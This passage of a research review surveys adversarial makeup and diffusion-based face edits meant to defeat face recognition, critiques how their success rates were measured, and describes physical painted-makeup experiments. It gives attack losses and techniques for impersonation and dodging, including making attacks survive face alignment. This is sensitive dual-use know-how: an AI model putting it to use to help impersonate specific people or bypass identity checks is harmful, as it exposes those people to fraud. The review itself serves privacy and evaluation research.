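In searches of a gallery of about 500 people, however, the target ranked first in only 35.0% of Wang and colleagues' tests and in the top five in 84.2%. When the target didn't rank first, the top result may often have been the user. DiffAIM's pictures had an FID of 15.6 and a PSNR of 27.7. They contain no added cosmetics, but a later paper's abstract calls DiffAIM a makeup method, so some researchers seem to use the term loosely.

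That paper is by Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*. Their program trains a small adapter for each pair of user and target, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights W of a layer unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

For a layer with 1,024 by 1,024 weights and a rank r of 16, the two matrices contain 32,768 numbers, about 3% as many as W. Adv-TGD trains them for 65 steps. It uses a much higher noise level than DiffAM, 60% of the way to the last noising step, so that the model can change the structure of the face.

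The attack loss ignores surrogates that already match the edited face to the target:

L_id = (1/K) · Σ max(0, τ_k + Δ − s_k)

Here τ_k is the threshold of surrogate k, and Δ is a small safety margin. If τ_k + Δ is 0.3 for all three surrogates, similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give a loss of 0, while 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.1. Other terms make the face less similar to the user's and match it to a short text description of the target, such as "a square face" or "thin eyebrows".

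As training proceeds, the jawline, eye shape and skin texture become more like the target's. The face is clearly altered, but it is still close to the original by the usual measures, with a PSNR of 28.2 and an SSIM of 0.981.

Ahmadieh and Karimian also compared masks in a test against IR152, which gives better evidence about area than MASQUE's example pictures do:

| Area that Adv-TGD could change | Success rate | PSNR |
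|---|---|---|
| Pixels to which the surrogates were most sensitive | 77.5% | 28.8 |
| Face, including the jawline | 87.5% | 25.3 |
| Both of these areas combined, with soft edges | 91.0% | 28.2 |
| Whole picture | 88.5% | 23.5 |

Confining the changes to the most sensitive pixels lowered the attack's score by 10 percentage points compared with changing the face. With two other image generators, the drops were 12.5 and 17.8 points. Extending the changes beyond the face added little or nothing with Stable Diffusion, but raised the score by 5 points with FLUX.1, a newer model. These results support covering most of the face, but they come from changes to its structure and may not hold for cosmetics.

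*DiffAttack*, by the same two researchers, uses no mask and trains a similar adapter for 45 steps on the whole picture. They argue that masks often leave unnatural halos around the face, but in *Adv-TGD* they found that editing the whole picture severely distorted the background. DiffAttack had worse image scores than the masked version, with a PSNR of 24.5 and an SSIM of 0.961.

DiffAttack's success rates don't provide independent confirmation. Each of the eight rates is about 0.988 times the corresponding Adv-TGD rate, and separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio.

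Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-Guard*, combine the attack with edits that a user might want anyway, such as purple-red hair, glasses, lipstick or eye shadow. Their program uses FLUX.1, which turns noise into a picture along a nearly straight path. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed in which to change the latent. Flux-Guard combines two velocities:

v = M · v_new + (1 − M) · v_old

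The method follows the new prompt inside the mask and reconstructs the original photograph elsewhere. The last 5 of the 25 steps then move the face towards the target, but the published algorithm doesn't apply the mask to this attack. A user who asks only for lipstick may therefore get changes elsewhere on the face too.

Flux-Guard weakens its attack as the picture becomes more different from the edited but unattacked version. The attack has a weight of 0.89 when the perceptual difference between the two is 0.2, and 0.16 when it is 0.4. Without this adjustment, success against FaceNet fell from 62.9% to 46.5%. Overall, Flux-Guard succeeded in 86.5% of verification attempts on CelebA-HQ and 75.6% on LADN. It made the target the top result in 58.5% of searches, compared with 33.0% for DiffAM in the same test.

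### Is there still a reason to use makeup?

Developers of the newer programs object to makeup for several reasons. Wang and colleagues write in the Flux-Guard paper that some styles attract attention and that makeup attacks transfer poorly to unseen models. The DiffAIM paper attributes the poor transfer to makeup's focus on local features. Ahmadieh and Karimian add in both of their papers that large makeup datasets introduce demographic bias.

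Visible makeup isn't always a fault, though the complaint about visibility is fair for blue eyebrows. Unlike a different jawline, new lipstick has an ordinary explanation. People who never wear makeup may still prefer a subtle change to the face.

The evidence on whether dropping makeup improves transferability is mixed. In their developers' own tests, the newer programs beat DiffAM by an average of 8 to 11 percentage points. But they also use different generators and attack losses, and optimise each photograph separately, so the gain may not come from dropping makeup. If it did, it should also appear against FaceNet, the model that earlier makeup struggled to fool. DiffAIM and Flux-Guard did improve on DiffAM there, but Adv-TGD scored 63.4% on both datasets, only slightly above DiffAM's 63.0% and 61.1%.

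The objection about datasets applies more to how some programs learn makeup than to makeup itself. Shamshad and colleagues had already worked without makeup datasets in 2024, and MASQUE doesn't need one either, although Stable Diffusion may have its own biases. Ahmadieh and Karimian don't break down their main results by demographic group, so they don't show that abandoning makeup makes protection more equal.

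The four newer programs also return to impersonation, so Kwon and Zhang's original objection applies to them. The programs' main results show how often a face matched the target, not how often the system failed to recognise the user. The second figure matters more for privacy, and a comparison with MASQUE would need it.

Makeup's other advantage is that someone could, at least in principle, wear it. This doesn't matter to a person who only wants to protect photographs online. But a protester could wear lipstick and eye shadow in the street if they can reproduce the design, which they couldn't do with a digital edit to their jawline.

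## Can the reported success rates be trusted?

The reported rates are a poor guide to how often the makeup would work against a deployed system. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how researchers had tested thirteen methods of hiding faces from recognition systems, including Adv-Makeup, AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect, DiffAM and DiffProtect. They read the evaluation code for the ten methods whose teams had released it. They object that most tests gave the recognition model a kind of picture that no deployed system would give it, then compared the scores with thresholds that didn't suit that kind of picture. They don't accuse anyone of misreporting results.

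### The wrong picture

A deployed system aligns a face, fitting the eyes, nose and mouth to a template, before trying to recognise it. Of the thirteen papers, only TIP-IM, which presents a noise-based privacy tool, did the same in its tests. AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect and two others cropped each photograph to a box around the face without aligning it. DiffAM, DiffProtect and four others shrank the whole photograph, background included, to the size the model accepts. Adv-Makeup also used whole pictures, but they came from a collection of faces in a standard position. The remaining paper doesn't explain how it prepared the pictures.

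On 256-pixel portraits from FFHQ, alignment selects a region about 199 pixels wide and shrinks it to 112 pixels. The usual test shrinks the full 256-pixel width to 112 pixels. The face is thus 1.28 times larger in the aligned picture, and each of its pixels comes from a slightly different spot in the original. An attack optimised for one version can be weaker on the other.

The type of picture used in a test can also change which method looks best. TIP-IM optimises its noise on aligned faces. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran it, dodging succeeded in 42.9% of attempts with aligned faces but in only 17.8% with whole photographs. Makeup papers often report that TIP-IM does worse than their own methods, and they may have underestimated it if they tested it on whole photographs. However, Parlayıcı and colleagues didn't use all of TIP-IM's original settings, and most of the makeup papers compared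 impersonation rates, not dodging rates.

### Four thresholds from 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each of the standard recognition models. The earliest known copy is in Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021, which labels them as thresholds for a false-accept rate (FAR) of 1%. The same values, to six decimal places, are in the code of seven later methods. None of the papers explains how the thresholds were calculated.

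To calibrate a threshold, a researcher compares many pairs of different people and chooses the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceed. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this with 500 unaltered FFHQ photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. They also counted how many pairs the inherited thresholds would wrongly accept:

| Model | Inherited threshold | Calibrated threshold, whole photographs | False accepts at the inherited threshold, whole photographs | False accepts at the inherited threshold, aligned faces |
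|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.32% | 1.41% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.67% | 1.82% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.38% | 2.04% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.36% | 0.79% |

The inherited thresholds are roughly right for aligned faces but too low for whole photographs. Whole photographs of different people score as more similar because they share framing and background, so the threshold has to be higher to keep false accepts at 1%. FFHQ doesn't label who is in each picture, so the researchers repeated the test with 500 labelled people from CelebA-HQ. In that test, the inherited thresholds gave false accept rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned faces.

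The older papers contain a possible sign of this problem. In *DiffAM*'s CelebA-HQ results, unaltered photographs matched the target most often on MobileFace, followed by IRSE50, IR152 and FaceNet. The models' false-accept rates in the labelled test follow the same order, at 8.9%, 4.6%, 4.5% and 1.5%. Low thresholds probably explain some of these matches, though others may reflect who the targets were, since there were only four.

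Tests on whole photographs with the inherited thresholds make impersonation look too easy and dodging look too hard. For MobileFace, the inherited threshold is 0.302 and the calibrated threshold is 0.402. An altered photograph with a similarity of 0.35 to the target would therefore count as a successful impersonation at the inherited threshold but not at the calibrated one. If the similarity of 0.35 were instead to the user's own photograph, the system would still recognise the user at the inherited threshold, and the dodge would succeed only at the calibrated one.

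### AMT-GAN and DiffAM, tested again

Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the published code of two makeup programs, the GAN-based AMT-GAN and the diffusion-based DiffAM. They measured impersonation with both kinds of picture and both sets of thresholds:

| Program | Whole photographs, inherited thresholds | Aligned faces, inherited thresholds | Whole photographs, calibrated thresholds | Aligned faces, calibrated thresholds |
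|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN | 30.2% | 17.4% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| DiffAM | 31.6% | 25.9% | 14.7% | 22.8% |

Calibrating the thresholds, with the makeup and pictures unchanged, cut both programs' success rates on whole photographs by more than half, from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. More than half of the apparent successes therefore depended on thresholds that were too low.

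Alignment also seems to weaken the makeup, but only with the inherited thresholds. With calibrated thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate was 1.3 percentage points lower on aligned faces than on whole photographs, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2 points lower to 1.5 points higher, so there is no clear evidence that alignment hurts it. DiffAM's success rate was 8.1 points higher on aligned faces. Almost all of this gain came from MobileFace, whose calibrated threshold is much lower for aligned faces (0.288) than for whole photographs (0.402), so it probably shouldn't count as a general advantage of DiffAM's makeup.

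The last column is the closest of the four to a deployed system. There, the makeup appears to have impersonated the target in roughly one attempt in eight for AMT-GAN and one in four or five for DiffAM. These figures come from only 149 photographs for AMT-GAN and 100 for DiffAM, and from models that are several years old.

The new figures are also not corrected versions of the published results. DiffAM reported an average success rate of 75.79% on CelebA-HQ, while the new run reached only 31.6% even with the old thresholds and whole photographs. The scoring doesn't explain the gap, because DiffAM's own evaluation code gave 30.8% on the same pictures. The new run must have produced weaker makeup, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

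They tested one likely reason for the gap, which is that the published result is an average over five reference makeups, while the released program uses one by default. Averaging over five raised DiffAM's score for one target person from 33.8% to 40.0%, which closed only 15% of the gap with the published result. The original test also divided 1,000 photographs among four target people, while the new one matched the same 100 photographs to all four.

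If the original makeup was much stronger, its similarity scores may have been far above the thresholds, and calibration would then have lowered its success rate less. We therefore can't estimate a corrected result by halving 75.79%.

In the new runs, success also depended heavily on the makeup style and the target person. DiffAM's success rate ranged from 49% to 81% against IRSE50, and from 3% to 16% against FaceNet, depending on the reference makeup. With the makeup fixed, the rate against IRSE50 ranged from 2% to 64% depending on the target person. An average over a few styles and four people is therefore an unreliable estimate of the success rate for a new user.

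Reported success rates can differ even when papers state the same settings. The papers on DiffAM and Adv-CPG, a 2025 method for generating altered portraits, both test AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ at the same nominal thresholds. The DiffAM paper reports a 77.0% success rate for AMT-GAN against IRSE50, while the Adv-CPG paper reports 53.3%. Across the four models, the two papers' figures differ by an average of 15.3 points, and neither paper explains the difference.

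### Why alignment hurts noise more than makeup

Alignment weakens some noise attacks much more. MI-FGSM, a standard attack, adds faint noise to the whole photograph, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. In a dodging test on 1,000 FFHQ photographs with calibrated thresholds, its success rate fell from 54.8% on whole photographs to 24.4% on aligned faces, a relative loss of 56%. The loss depends on how the attacker prepares pictures for the surrogate models. It was 36% in a smaller test where each surrogate received pictures prepared in the standard way for that model.

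Fine noise is fragile because its effect depends on which pixels the software keeps when it shrinks the picture. Suppose neighbouring pixels are alternately 16 levels too light and 16 too dark, and the software keeps every second pixel. If it keeps the light ones, the whole area becomes lighter, but moving the sampling points by one pixel makes the area darker. An area of lipstick that is evenly 16 levels too dark looks the same in both cases.

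Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the smaller picture. Against IR152, MI-FGSM's success rate fell by 55.5 percentage points. AMT-GAN's fell by an average of only 2.0 points and DiffAM's by 1.2, as one would expect of smooth makeup.

Another experiment separated the effect of fine detail from that of location. The researchers made four versions of a noise attack, all with the same average strength. They spread the noise evenly or concentrated it on the face, and made it either fine (256 by 256 values) or coarse (64 by 64 values, enlarged to fit the photograph). The percentages are dodging rates:

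| Noise | Whole photographs | Aligned faces | Loss from alignment | Loss from a half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, fine | 60.1% | 38.4% | 21.7 points | 31.2 points |
| On the face, fine | 92.9% | 86.0% | 6.9 points | 16.6 points |
| Even, coarse | 41.3% | 31.5% | 9.8 points | 0.4 points |
| On the face, coarse | 91.8% | 87.6% | 4.2 points | 0.2 points |

Concentrating the noise on the face reduced the loss from alignment, and making it coarse almost eliminated the loss from the half-pixel shift. Makeup is usually on the face and fairly smooth, so these results may explain why it survived so well.

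But the noise on the face could also change a pixel by up to 32 levels instead of 16. Some of the advantage may come from this extra strength on the face, even though the average strength was equal. The experiment also tested dodging with noise, while the tests of AMT-GAN and DiffAM measured impersonation with makeup.

There is independent evidence that the way pictures are prepared affects whether attacks succeed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three noise attacks on ArcFace with seven face detectors. The attacks almost always succeeded when the attacker and the system used the same detector. In the worst cases, changing the detector cut success from 100% to 22%, because different detectors crop the face differently. How pixels were calculated when shrinking the picture made little difference.

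These tests left out alignment, a step that removes much of the variation between detectors. When Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced the MTCNN detector with RetinaFace in an aligned test, MI-FGSM's success rose only from 24.4% to 25.2%. An attacker who expects alignment therefore has less need to guess which detector the system uses.

Attackers can also prepare for alignment by including it in the optimisation. The program aligns the face before each surrogate scores it, then calculates how to change the original photograph. This raised MI-FGSM's success on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%. LowKey, another noise-based privacy tool, had already used this technique in 2021. It should also be possible with makeup, but the new study didn't try it.

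### Newer models and commercial services

The four standard models date from 2016 to 2019, and attackers have used them as surrogates for years. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore tested noise attacks on three newer models that none of the attacks had used. On these models, MI-FGSM's dodging rate was 40.9% on whole photographs and 1.9% on aligned faces. The rate for the researchers' own attack, which concentrates noise on the face, fell from 75.5% on whole photographs to 35.1% on aligned faces. On the older models, it fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

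They also sent about 100 altered photographs to two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition:

| Noise attack | Laboratory test, whole photographs | Laboratory test, aligned faces | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| The researchers' own attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |

The aligned tests predicted the commercial results much better. Their predictions for Face++ were off by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 31.7 for whole photographs, when two further versions of these attacks that allowed for alignment are included. Even the aligned tests overestimated the attacks' success against Rekognition, so a good laboratory test can't replace a test on the service itself.

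The researchers didn't test makeup attacks on the newer models or the commercial services. AMT-GAN and DiffAM may do better there than MI-FGSM, since they didn't depend on fine noise in the earlier tests. But the researchers' own attack also held up well against alignment on the older models, and its success rate then fell by more than half on the newer ones. Makeup's resilience on four old models is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against current systems.

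### Impersonation and dodging measure different things

A high impersonation rate doesn't guarantee privacy, because the system may still recognise the user. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, explain why this is common in black-box attacks. A system accepts any face whose embedding is close enough to a stored one, so each stored person has a region of accepted embeddings. These regions can overlap, so to be recognised only as the target, a face must enter the target's region and leave the user's.

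An impersonation attack usually stops near the edge of the target's region. By then, the altered face has often left the user's region on the surrogate model. But the regions differ between models, so on another model the same picture may fall inside both the user's region and the target's.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with noise optimised for impersonation on MobileFace. The pictures also dodged MobileFace in 99.2% of attempts. Against models that the attack hadn't used, impersonation succeeded in 25.6% of attempts on average, but dodging succeeded in only 2.2% against IR152 and 18.2% against FaceNet. These tests used a FAR of 0.1%, and a threshold that strict should have made dodging easier.

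Adding a dodging term to the attack loss raised the dodging rates to 3.9% and 26.5%. The researchers then removed the weakest parts of the noise and filled the gaps with changes that favoured dodging. This brought the rates to 5.4% and 32.5% without reducing impersonation, but most of the pictures still didn't hide the user.

In *MASQUE*'s verification tests, makeup designed for impersonation hid the user more often than this noise, though the two sets of tests differ. DiffAM's lead over AMT-GAN depended on the dataset. On CelebA-HQ, DiffAM hid the user in 38.6% of attempts, barely above AMT-GAN's 37.3%, although its developers had reported a 31-point lead in impersonation on that dataset. On VGG-Face2-HQ, DiffAM led 58.9% to 26.9%. An impersonation ranking therefore doesn't reliably show which program protects privacy better.

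### What a sound evaluation would fix

A sound test would align the altered photograph with a standard detector and template before scoring it. The researchers would then prepare labelled photographs of different people in the same way, use them to calibrate a threshold for each model, and publish the thresholds. Cropping the face to a box without aligning it isn't a safe compromise. When Parlayıcı and colleagues applied thresholds meant for aligned faces to faces cropped this way, the three newer models wrongly accepted 2.6% to 8.9% of pairs.

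Papers should report impersonation and dodging results separately, each next to the rate for unaltered photographs. A dodging test should also compare the altered photograph with other pictures of the same person, as a real system would. Most papers in the survey instead compared it with the unaltered version of the same picture. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated their test with up to nine other photographs of each of 142 people, and alignment still lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 27.5 points.

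They also recommend reporting how much the similarity score changes, because success rates can hide the effect of alignment. For dodging, they calculate:

Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned

Δcos is the similarity between the altered and unaltered photographs when both are whole, minus their similarity when both are aligned faces. If the similarity is 0.25 with whole photographs and 0.36 with aligned faces, Δcos is −0.11. A negative value means that the test on whole photographs exaggerated the protection. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so the result doesn't depend on how the threshold was calibrated.

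In one test, the researchers varied MI-FGSM's maximum change per pixel from 8 to 32 levels. Alignment lowered the success rate by 2.7 to 22.2 percentage points, while Δcos stayed between −0.028 and −0.037. The drop looked small at 8 levels mainly because the attack succeeded in only 3.2% of attempts even without alignment. But Δcos can't replace the success rate, because it doesn't show whether the system still recognises the person.

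Evaluations of makeup attacks should also include many reference styles and target people, because DiffAM's results vary widely across them. The survey didn't cover MASQUE, DiffAIM, Adv-TGD, DiffAttack or Flux-Guard, so it doesn't show how close they would come to their reported success rates in such a test.

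## What happened when adversarial makeup was painted on real faces?

In a 2021 experiment, adversarial makeup almost completely stopped a face recognition system from recognising 20 people who walked past its cameras. In a 2026 experiment with another 20 people, the best painted pattern prevented only about one match in five. The two teams used different makeup, pictures and measures of success, which may explain much of the gap. Both tests avoid a weakness of most digital experiments because the software had to find and align a real face before scoring it.

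### Everyday makeup in a corridor

Guetta and colleagues ran the 2021 experiment. They designed makeup separately for each participant, using a frontal photograph and FaceNet as the surrogate. Their program compared that photograph, a, with other photographs of the participant, p, and with photographs of a randomly chosen stranger, n:

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.8)

FaceNet's training pulls photographs of the same person together, whereas reducing this loss pushes them apart. If the squared distance is 1.4 to the stranger and 0.5 to the participant's own photographs, the loss is 1.7. Makeup that changes these distances to 1.2 and 0.9 lowers the loss to 1.1.

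The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The program displayed these strengths as a heatmap, and the researchers added makeup to the most important area with YouCam Makeup, a virtual makeup tool. They limited themselves to eye shadow, lash makeup, blush, lipstick, contouring and eyebrow changes, all in everyday colours. They repeated these steps until the surrogate no longer recognised the face, then stopped to keep the makeup light. A makeup artist then copied the makeup from the finished picture onto the participant's face.

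The participants were ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28. Each walked along a corridor three times: bare-faced, in random makeup and in adversarial makeup. Two cameras filmed them from different angles and in different light. ArcFace compared each detected face with a gallery that contained two photographs of every participant and all the people in the LFW dataset. The table shows how often it recognised the participant, as a share of the frames with a detected face:

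| Participants | Bare face | Random makeup | Adversarial makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

ArcFace never recognised 12 of the 20 participants in their adversarial makeup. The highest recognition rate for any participant was 5.22%, or 6 of 115 frames. The system raised an alarm only after recognising someone in seven frames, so none of them would have set it off. Without makeup, the system had correctly identified all 20.

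The comparison with random makeup makes this result more convincing. In the digital pictures, the random makeup was slightly stronger on average than the adversarial makeup by a measure of colourfulness (2.85 against 2.64), yet ArcFace recognised every picture with random makeup and none with adversarial makeup. Placement and colour therefore seem to matter more than the amount of makeup. But the colourfulness measure may give little weight to dark brown contouring, so the adversarial makeup could have been heavier than its score suggests.

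Each participant walked only once in each condition, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. For example, ArcFace recognised one participant in 49.52% of frames without makeup and 54.46% with random makeup. Chance is much less likely to explain the fall in the average recognition rate from 47.57% to 1.22%.

The low rate for bare faces is a bigger problem, because it suggests that many scores were near the threshold even without makeup. One likely cause is small faces. The detector accepted faces as small as 15 by 15 pixels, which the software then enlarged to 112 by 112.

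The match threshold may also have been strict, which would make dodging easier. Guetta and colleagues give it as 0.42 and say they used cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. If 0.42 is a distance, a match required a similarity above 0.58. But they also describe a match as a similarity above the threshold, so 0.42 may be the similarity itself.

It is also slightly uncertain whether the attack was fully black-box. The paper names FaceNet as the surrogate everywhere except where it gives the surrogate's threshold, when it names ArcFace, the model that was supposed to be the unseen target. This is probably a mistake, but if the researchers did check their designs against ArcFace, they had information that a traveller at an airport wouldn't have.

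ArcFace was the only target, so the experiment can't show how well the makeup would work against other systems. The method is also hard to reproduce because the heatmap shows where a change would matter but not which cosmetic or colour to use, and the researchers made those choices by hand. Someone else using the same heatmap might need more makeup or fail to find a design that works.

### Makeup tested on short lists of people

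In *Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application*, also from 2021, the researchers generated full-face makeup with a CycleGAN. They trained a VGG16 network to distinguish eight colleagues from their laboratory, and had full access to it during the attack. The attack loss uses the scores Z that the network gives to the eight names:

L_adv = max(Z_own − Z_other, −5)

Z_own is the score for the wearer's name, and Z_other is the highest score for any other name. If Z_own is 9 and Z_other is 6, the loss is 3. Training lowers the loss until another name scores 5 higher than the wearer's, and a larger gap doesn't lower it further.

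The program blurred the picture of the made-up face before the network scored it. The blur imitated the soft edges and small errors of hand-applied makeup, so the design had to work even with imprecise borders. One of the colleagues then wore the makeup while the researchers filmed him with a phone.

The paper contradicts itself about the results of the physical test. The text gives the attack's accuracy as 84% for a network that started from pre-trained weights and 96% for one trained from scratch. The caption of the cited figure gives the same numbers as the rates at which the two networks recognised the attacker as himself.

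The caption is more plausible. The text also describes the network trained from scratch as more robust, because it recognised the attacker correctly even when the viewing angle changed. This fits a 96% recognition rate, but not a 96% attack success rate. The two figures may therefore be for the attacker without makeup.

A separate dodging test gave a clearer result. The network recognised the attacker wearing makeup in 0% of frames and misidentified him as one particular colleague in 34%. The impersonation tests were less successful, and some of the attempts are labelled as failures in the example pictures. Even the dodging result is weak evidence about surveillance, since the network could only output one of eight names and had no option for an unknown person.

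In 2023, An, Yao and colleagues, in *ImU*, attempted impersonation with makeup that works from several angles. Their program finds a StyleGAN code wᵢ for each of several photographs of the attacker in different poses. It then searches for a single change, d, that makes the recognition model identify all the edited pictures as the target:

G(wᵢ + d) → target, for every i

When the program optimised each photograph separately, it produced different makeup for different poses, which nobody could wear at once. Using the same change to the code, d, for every photograph solved this. The program also limited each number in d according to how much the corresponding number in the code normally varies between faces. With a simpler limit on the overall size of d, some faces turned green.

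Cosmetology students applied the makeup to real people, working from the original photographs, the edited versions and pictures of the difference between them. The researchers then photographed the painted face, calculated how it differed from the original photograph, and had the students correct the makeup until that difference was similar to the one in the edited version. One design included a pink and purple skin tone, pink lipstick, contouring and shorter, arched eyebrows.

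An and colleagues tested this design on a classifier they had trained on Clarifai, a commercial service, to recognise eight people. The classifier's confidence that the attacker was the target rose from at most 0.03 without makeup to above 0.9 with it, in all four photographs. In another test, VGG16 identified an attacker wearing the makeup as the target from among about 2,600 people, with confidences of roughly 0.83 to 0.99. Printed adversarial glasses failed in the same test.

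These are good demonstrations that cosmetics can reproduce a generated design, but they don't give a success rate. An and colleagues show only a few examples, and the students could correct their work after seeing it in a photograph. The Clarifai classifier also had a short list of names, and the attackers could use its confidence scores to improve the design.

The success rate also depends on the target. In the main digital tests, An and colleagues chose targets from the 20 people whom the model already scored as most similar to the attacker. When the target could be anyone the model could recognize, the average success rate was only 44.09%. An attacker who needs to impersonate a particular phone owner can't choose a lookalike.

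Other researchers confined their designs to the eyes. Yin and colleagues used temporary tattoos, which avoid painting errors. *Adv-Eye* (Pi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presented another eye makeup attack based on transferability.

### One pattern for every face

Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a pattern that anyone could paint without running a program on their own photographs. They therefore optimised stripes and chevrons on many faces at once. The program laid a pattern over photographs of people in LFW and adjusted its width, angle and colours to reduce this loss:

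L = (1/B) · Σ cos(y_b, y_anchor,b)

Here y_b is the embedding of face b with the pattern, y_anchor,b is the reference embedding for the same person, and B is the number of faces in the batch. A pattern that hides one person well but hardly affects the others improves this average only slightly. For example, lowering one similarity from 0.7 to 0.1 in a batch of ten reduces the loss by 0.06, the same as lowering all ten by 0.06.

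The researchers ran the optimisation ten times on each of four models, with different random starting patterns. Some runs could use any colour, while others had to stay within 4 levels out of 255 of a colour on a fixed list. They also tested whether small changes in colour, width and angle weakened the finished patterns. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, but by about four points for three of the ten models. However, the test changed colours by at most 4 levels, and real paint and lighting could easily cause larger errors.

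For the human test, painters applied three patterns to the 20 volunteers: a random pattern, chevrons in unrestricted colours and stripes in restricted colours. The researchers photographed everyone in five poses and at two distances, with and without paint. They also photographed glasses wearers with and without their glasses, taking 1,120 photographs in total.

The researchers set each model's threshold using the volunteers' bare-faced photographs, and measured accuracy as the share of same-person pairs that the model accepted as a match. The most effective pattern, the chevrons, reduced mean accuracy to 0.802, so about 20% of the pairs failed to match. Accuracy varied widely between models, with 0.487 for one version of FaceNet and 0.972 for IResNet18.

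Glasses didn't make the disguise more effective. Accuracy was on average 1.88 percentage points higher when participants wore them, although the two FaceNet models were an exception.

Several participants also reported that they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing an adversarial pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest Face ID may have a very strict threshold. But they don't say how many people tried, and Face ID also uses infrared light and depth, so these failures aren't good evidence about ordinary cameras.

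### An image generator as a substitute for paint

Before painting anyone, the researchers used GPT-5.2 through ChatGPT to simulate the patterns on faces. For each picture, they gave it the finished pattern, a bare face and an example with the pattern digitally blended over the face. GPT-5.2 then drew the pattern to follow the shape of the face, which looked more realistic than the flat overlay. ChatGPT's usage limits restricted the test to 92 pictures of 32 people from LFW.

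The simulation greatly overestimated the effect of the paint:

| Pattern | Mean accuracy in the GPT-5.2 simulation | Mean accuracy with real paint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.949 |
| Stripes, restricted colours | 0.693 | 0.828 |
| Chevrons, unrestricted colours | 0.262 | 0.802 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that the simulation generally ranked the three painted patterns correctly, though a random guess would get the order right one time in six. The chevrons beat the stripes by 0.431 in the simulation but by only 0.026 with real paint. Against three of the ten models, the stripes worked slightly better.

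Some of the overestimate probably comes from the photographs. LFW contains web pictures that may show the same person in different light, at different ages and through different cameras. The volunteers' photographs were all sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers took each person's pictures on a single day. Two bare-faced pictures of a volunteer were therefore unusually similar, so the paint could lower the score considerably without taking it below the threshold. The researchers found that the painted patterns shifted typical scores substantially towards the thresholds.

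GPT-5.2 also seems to have changed more than the paint. When the researchers digitally blended 100 random patterns over LFW photographs, the accuracy of IResNet100, a large conventional network, never fell below 0.960. When GPT-5.2 added two random patterns, accuracy fell to 0.762 and 0.581. The volunteers wore one of those two patterns in real paint, and the network's accuracy was 0.984.

The team had checked whether GPT-5.2 changes facial features by asking it to redraw faces without a pattern. The face recognition models still recognised at least 98% of the pairs. But GPT-5.2 may alter the eyes or the shape of the nose when it draws paint over them, and redrawing a bare face doesn't test this. A recognition failure in the simulation could therefore be due to the pattern, GPT-5.2's changes to the face, or both.

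### Which models resisted the paint?

The table shows the results for the chevrons. For models that exist in more than one version, the training dataset is in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy in the simulation | Accuracy with real paint |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 0.162 | 0.487 |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 0.035 | 0.553 |
| IResNet50 (SFace, synthetic faces) | 0.041 | 0.680 |
| IResNet50 (IDiff-Face, synthetic faces) | 0.365 | 0.787 |
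| IResNet50 (Glint360K) | 0.310 | 0.801 |
| TransFace | 0.497 | 0.907 |
| SwinFace | 0.487 | 0.941 |
| EdgeFace | 0.442 | 0.944 |
| IResNet100 | 0.117 | 0.950 |
| IResNet18 | 0.168 | 0.972 |

TransFace, SwinFace and EdgeFace use transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of a picture. The other seven are convolutional networks, which build their analysis from small neighbouring areas. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are significantly more robust. This was clear in the simulation, where all three transformers did better than every convolutional network.

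The results with real paint support this conclusion less well. All three transformers kept an accuracy above 0.9, but IResNet18 and IResNet100 did better. The fairest comparison is between TransFace and the three ordinary IResNets, because all four were trained on the same dataset, Glint360K. TransFace came third of the four, though it may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had optimised the chevrons against it.

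Borsukiewicz and colleagues also note that the attack was much less effective on the larger IResNets. But size doesn't explain the painted results, since IResNet18, the smallest of the three, resisted best and IResNet50 did worst. Both FaceNets and the two networks trained on synthetic faces were easier to fool, so differences in training data may matter at least as much as size. These explanations are hard to separate with only ten models and one set of volunteers.

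The simulation didn't reliably predict which models would be easiest to fool with real paint. IResNet100 was one of the easiest to fool in the simulation but one of the hardest with real paint. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

### Why did the makeup work so much better in 2021?

| Study | People who wore the makeup | Access to the attacked model | Makeup | Main physical result |
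|---|---|---|---|---|
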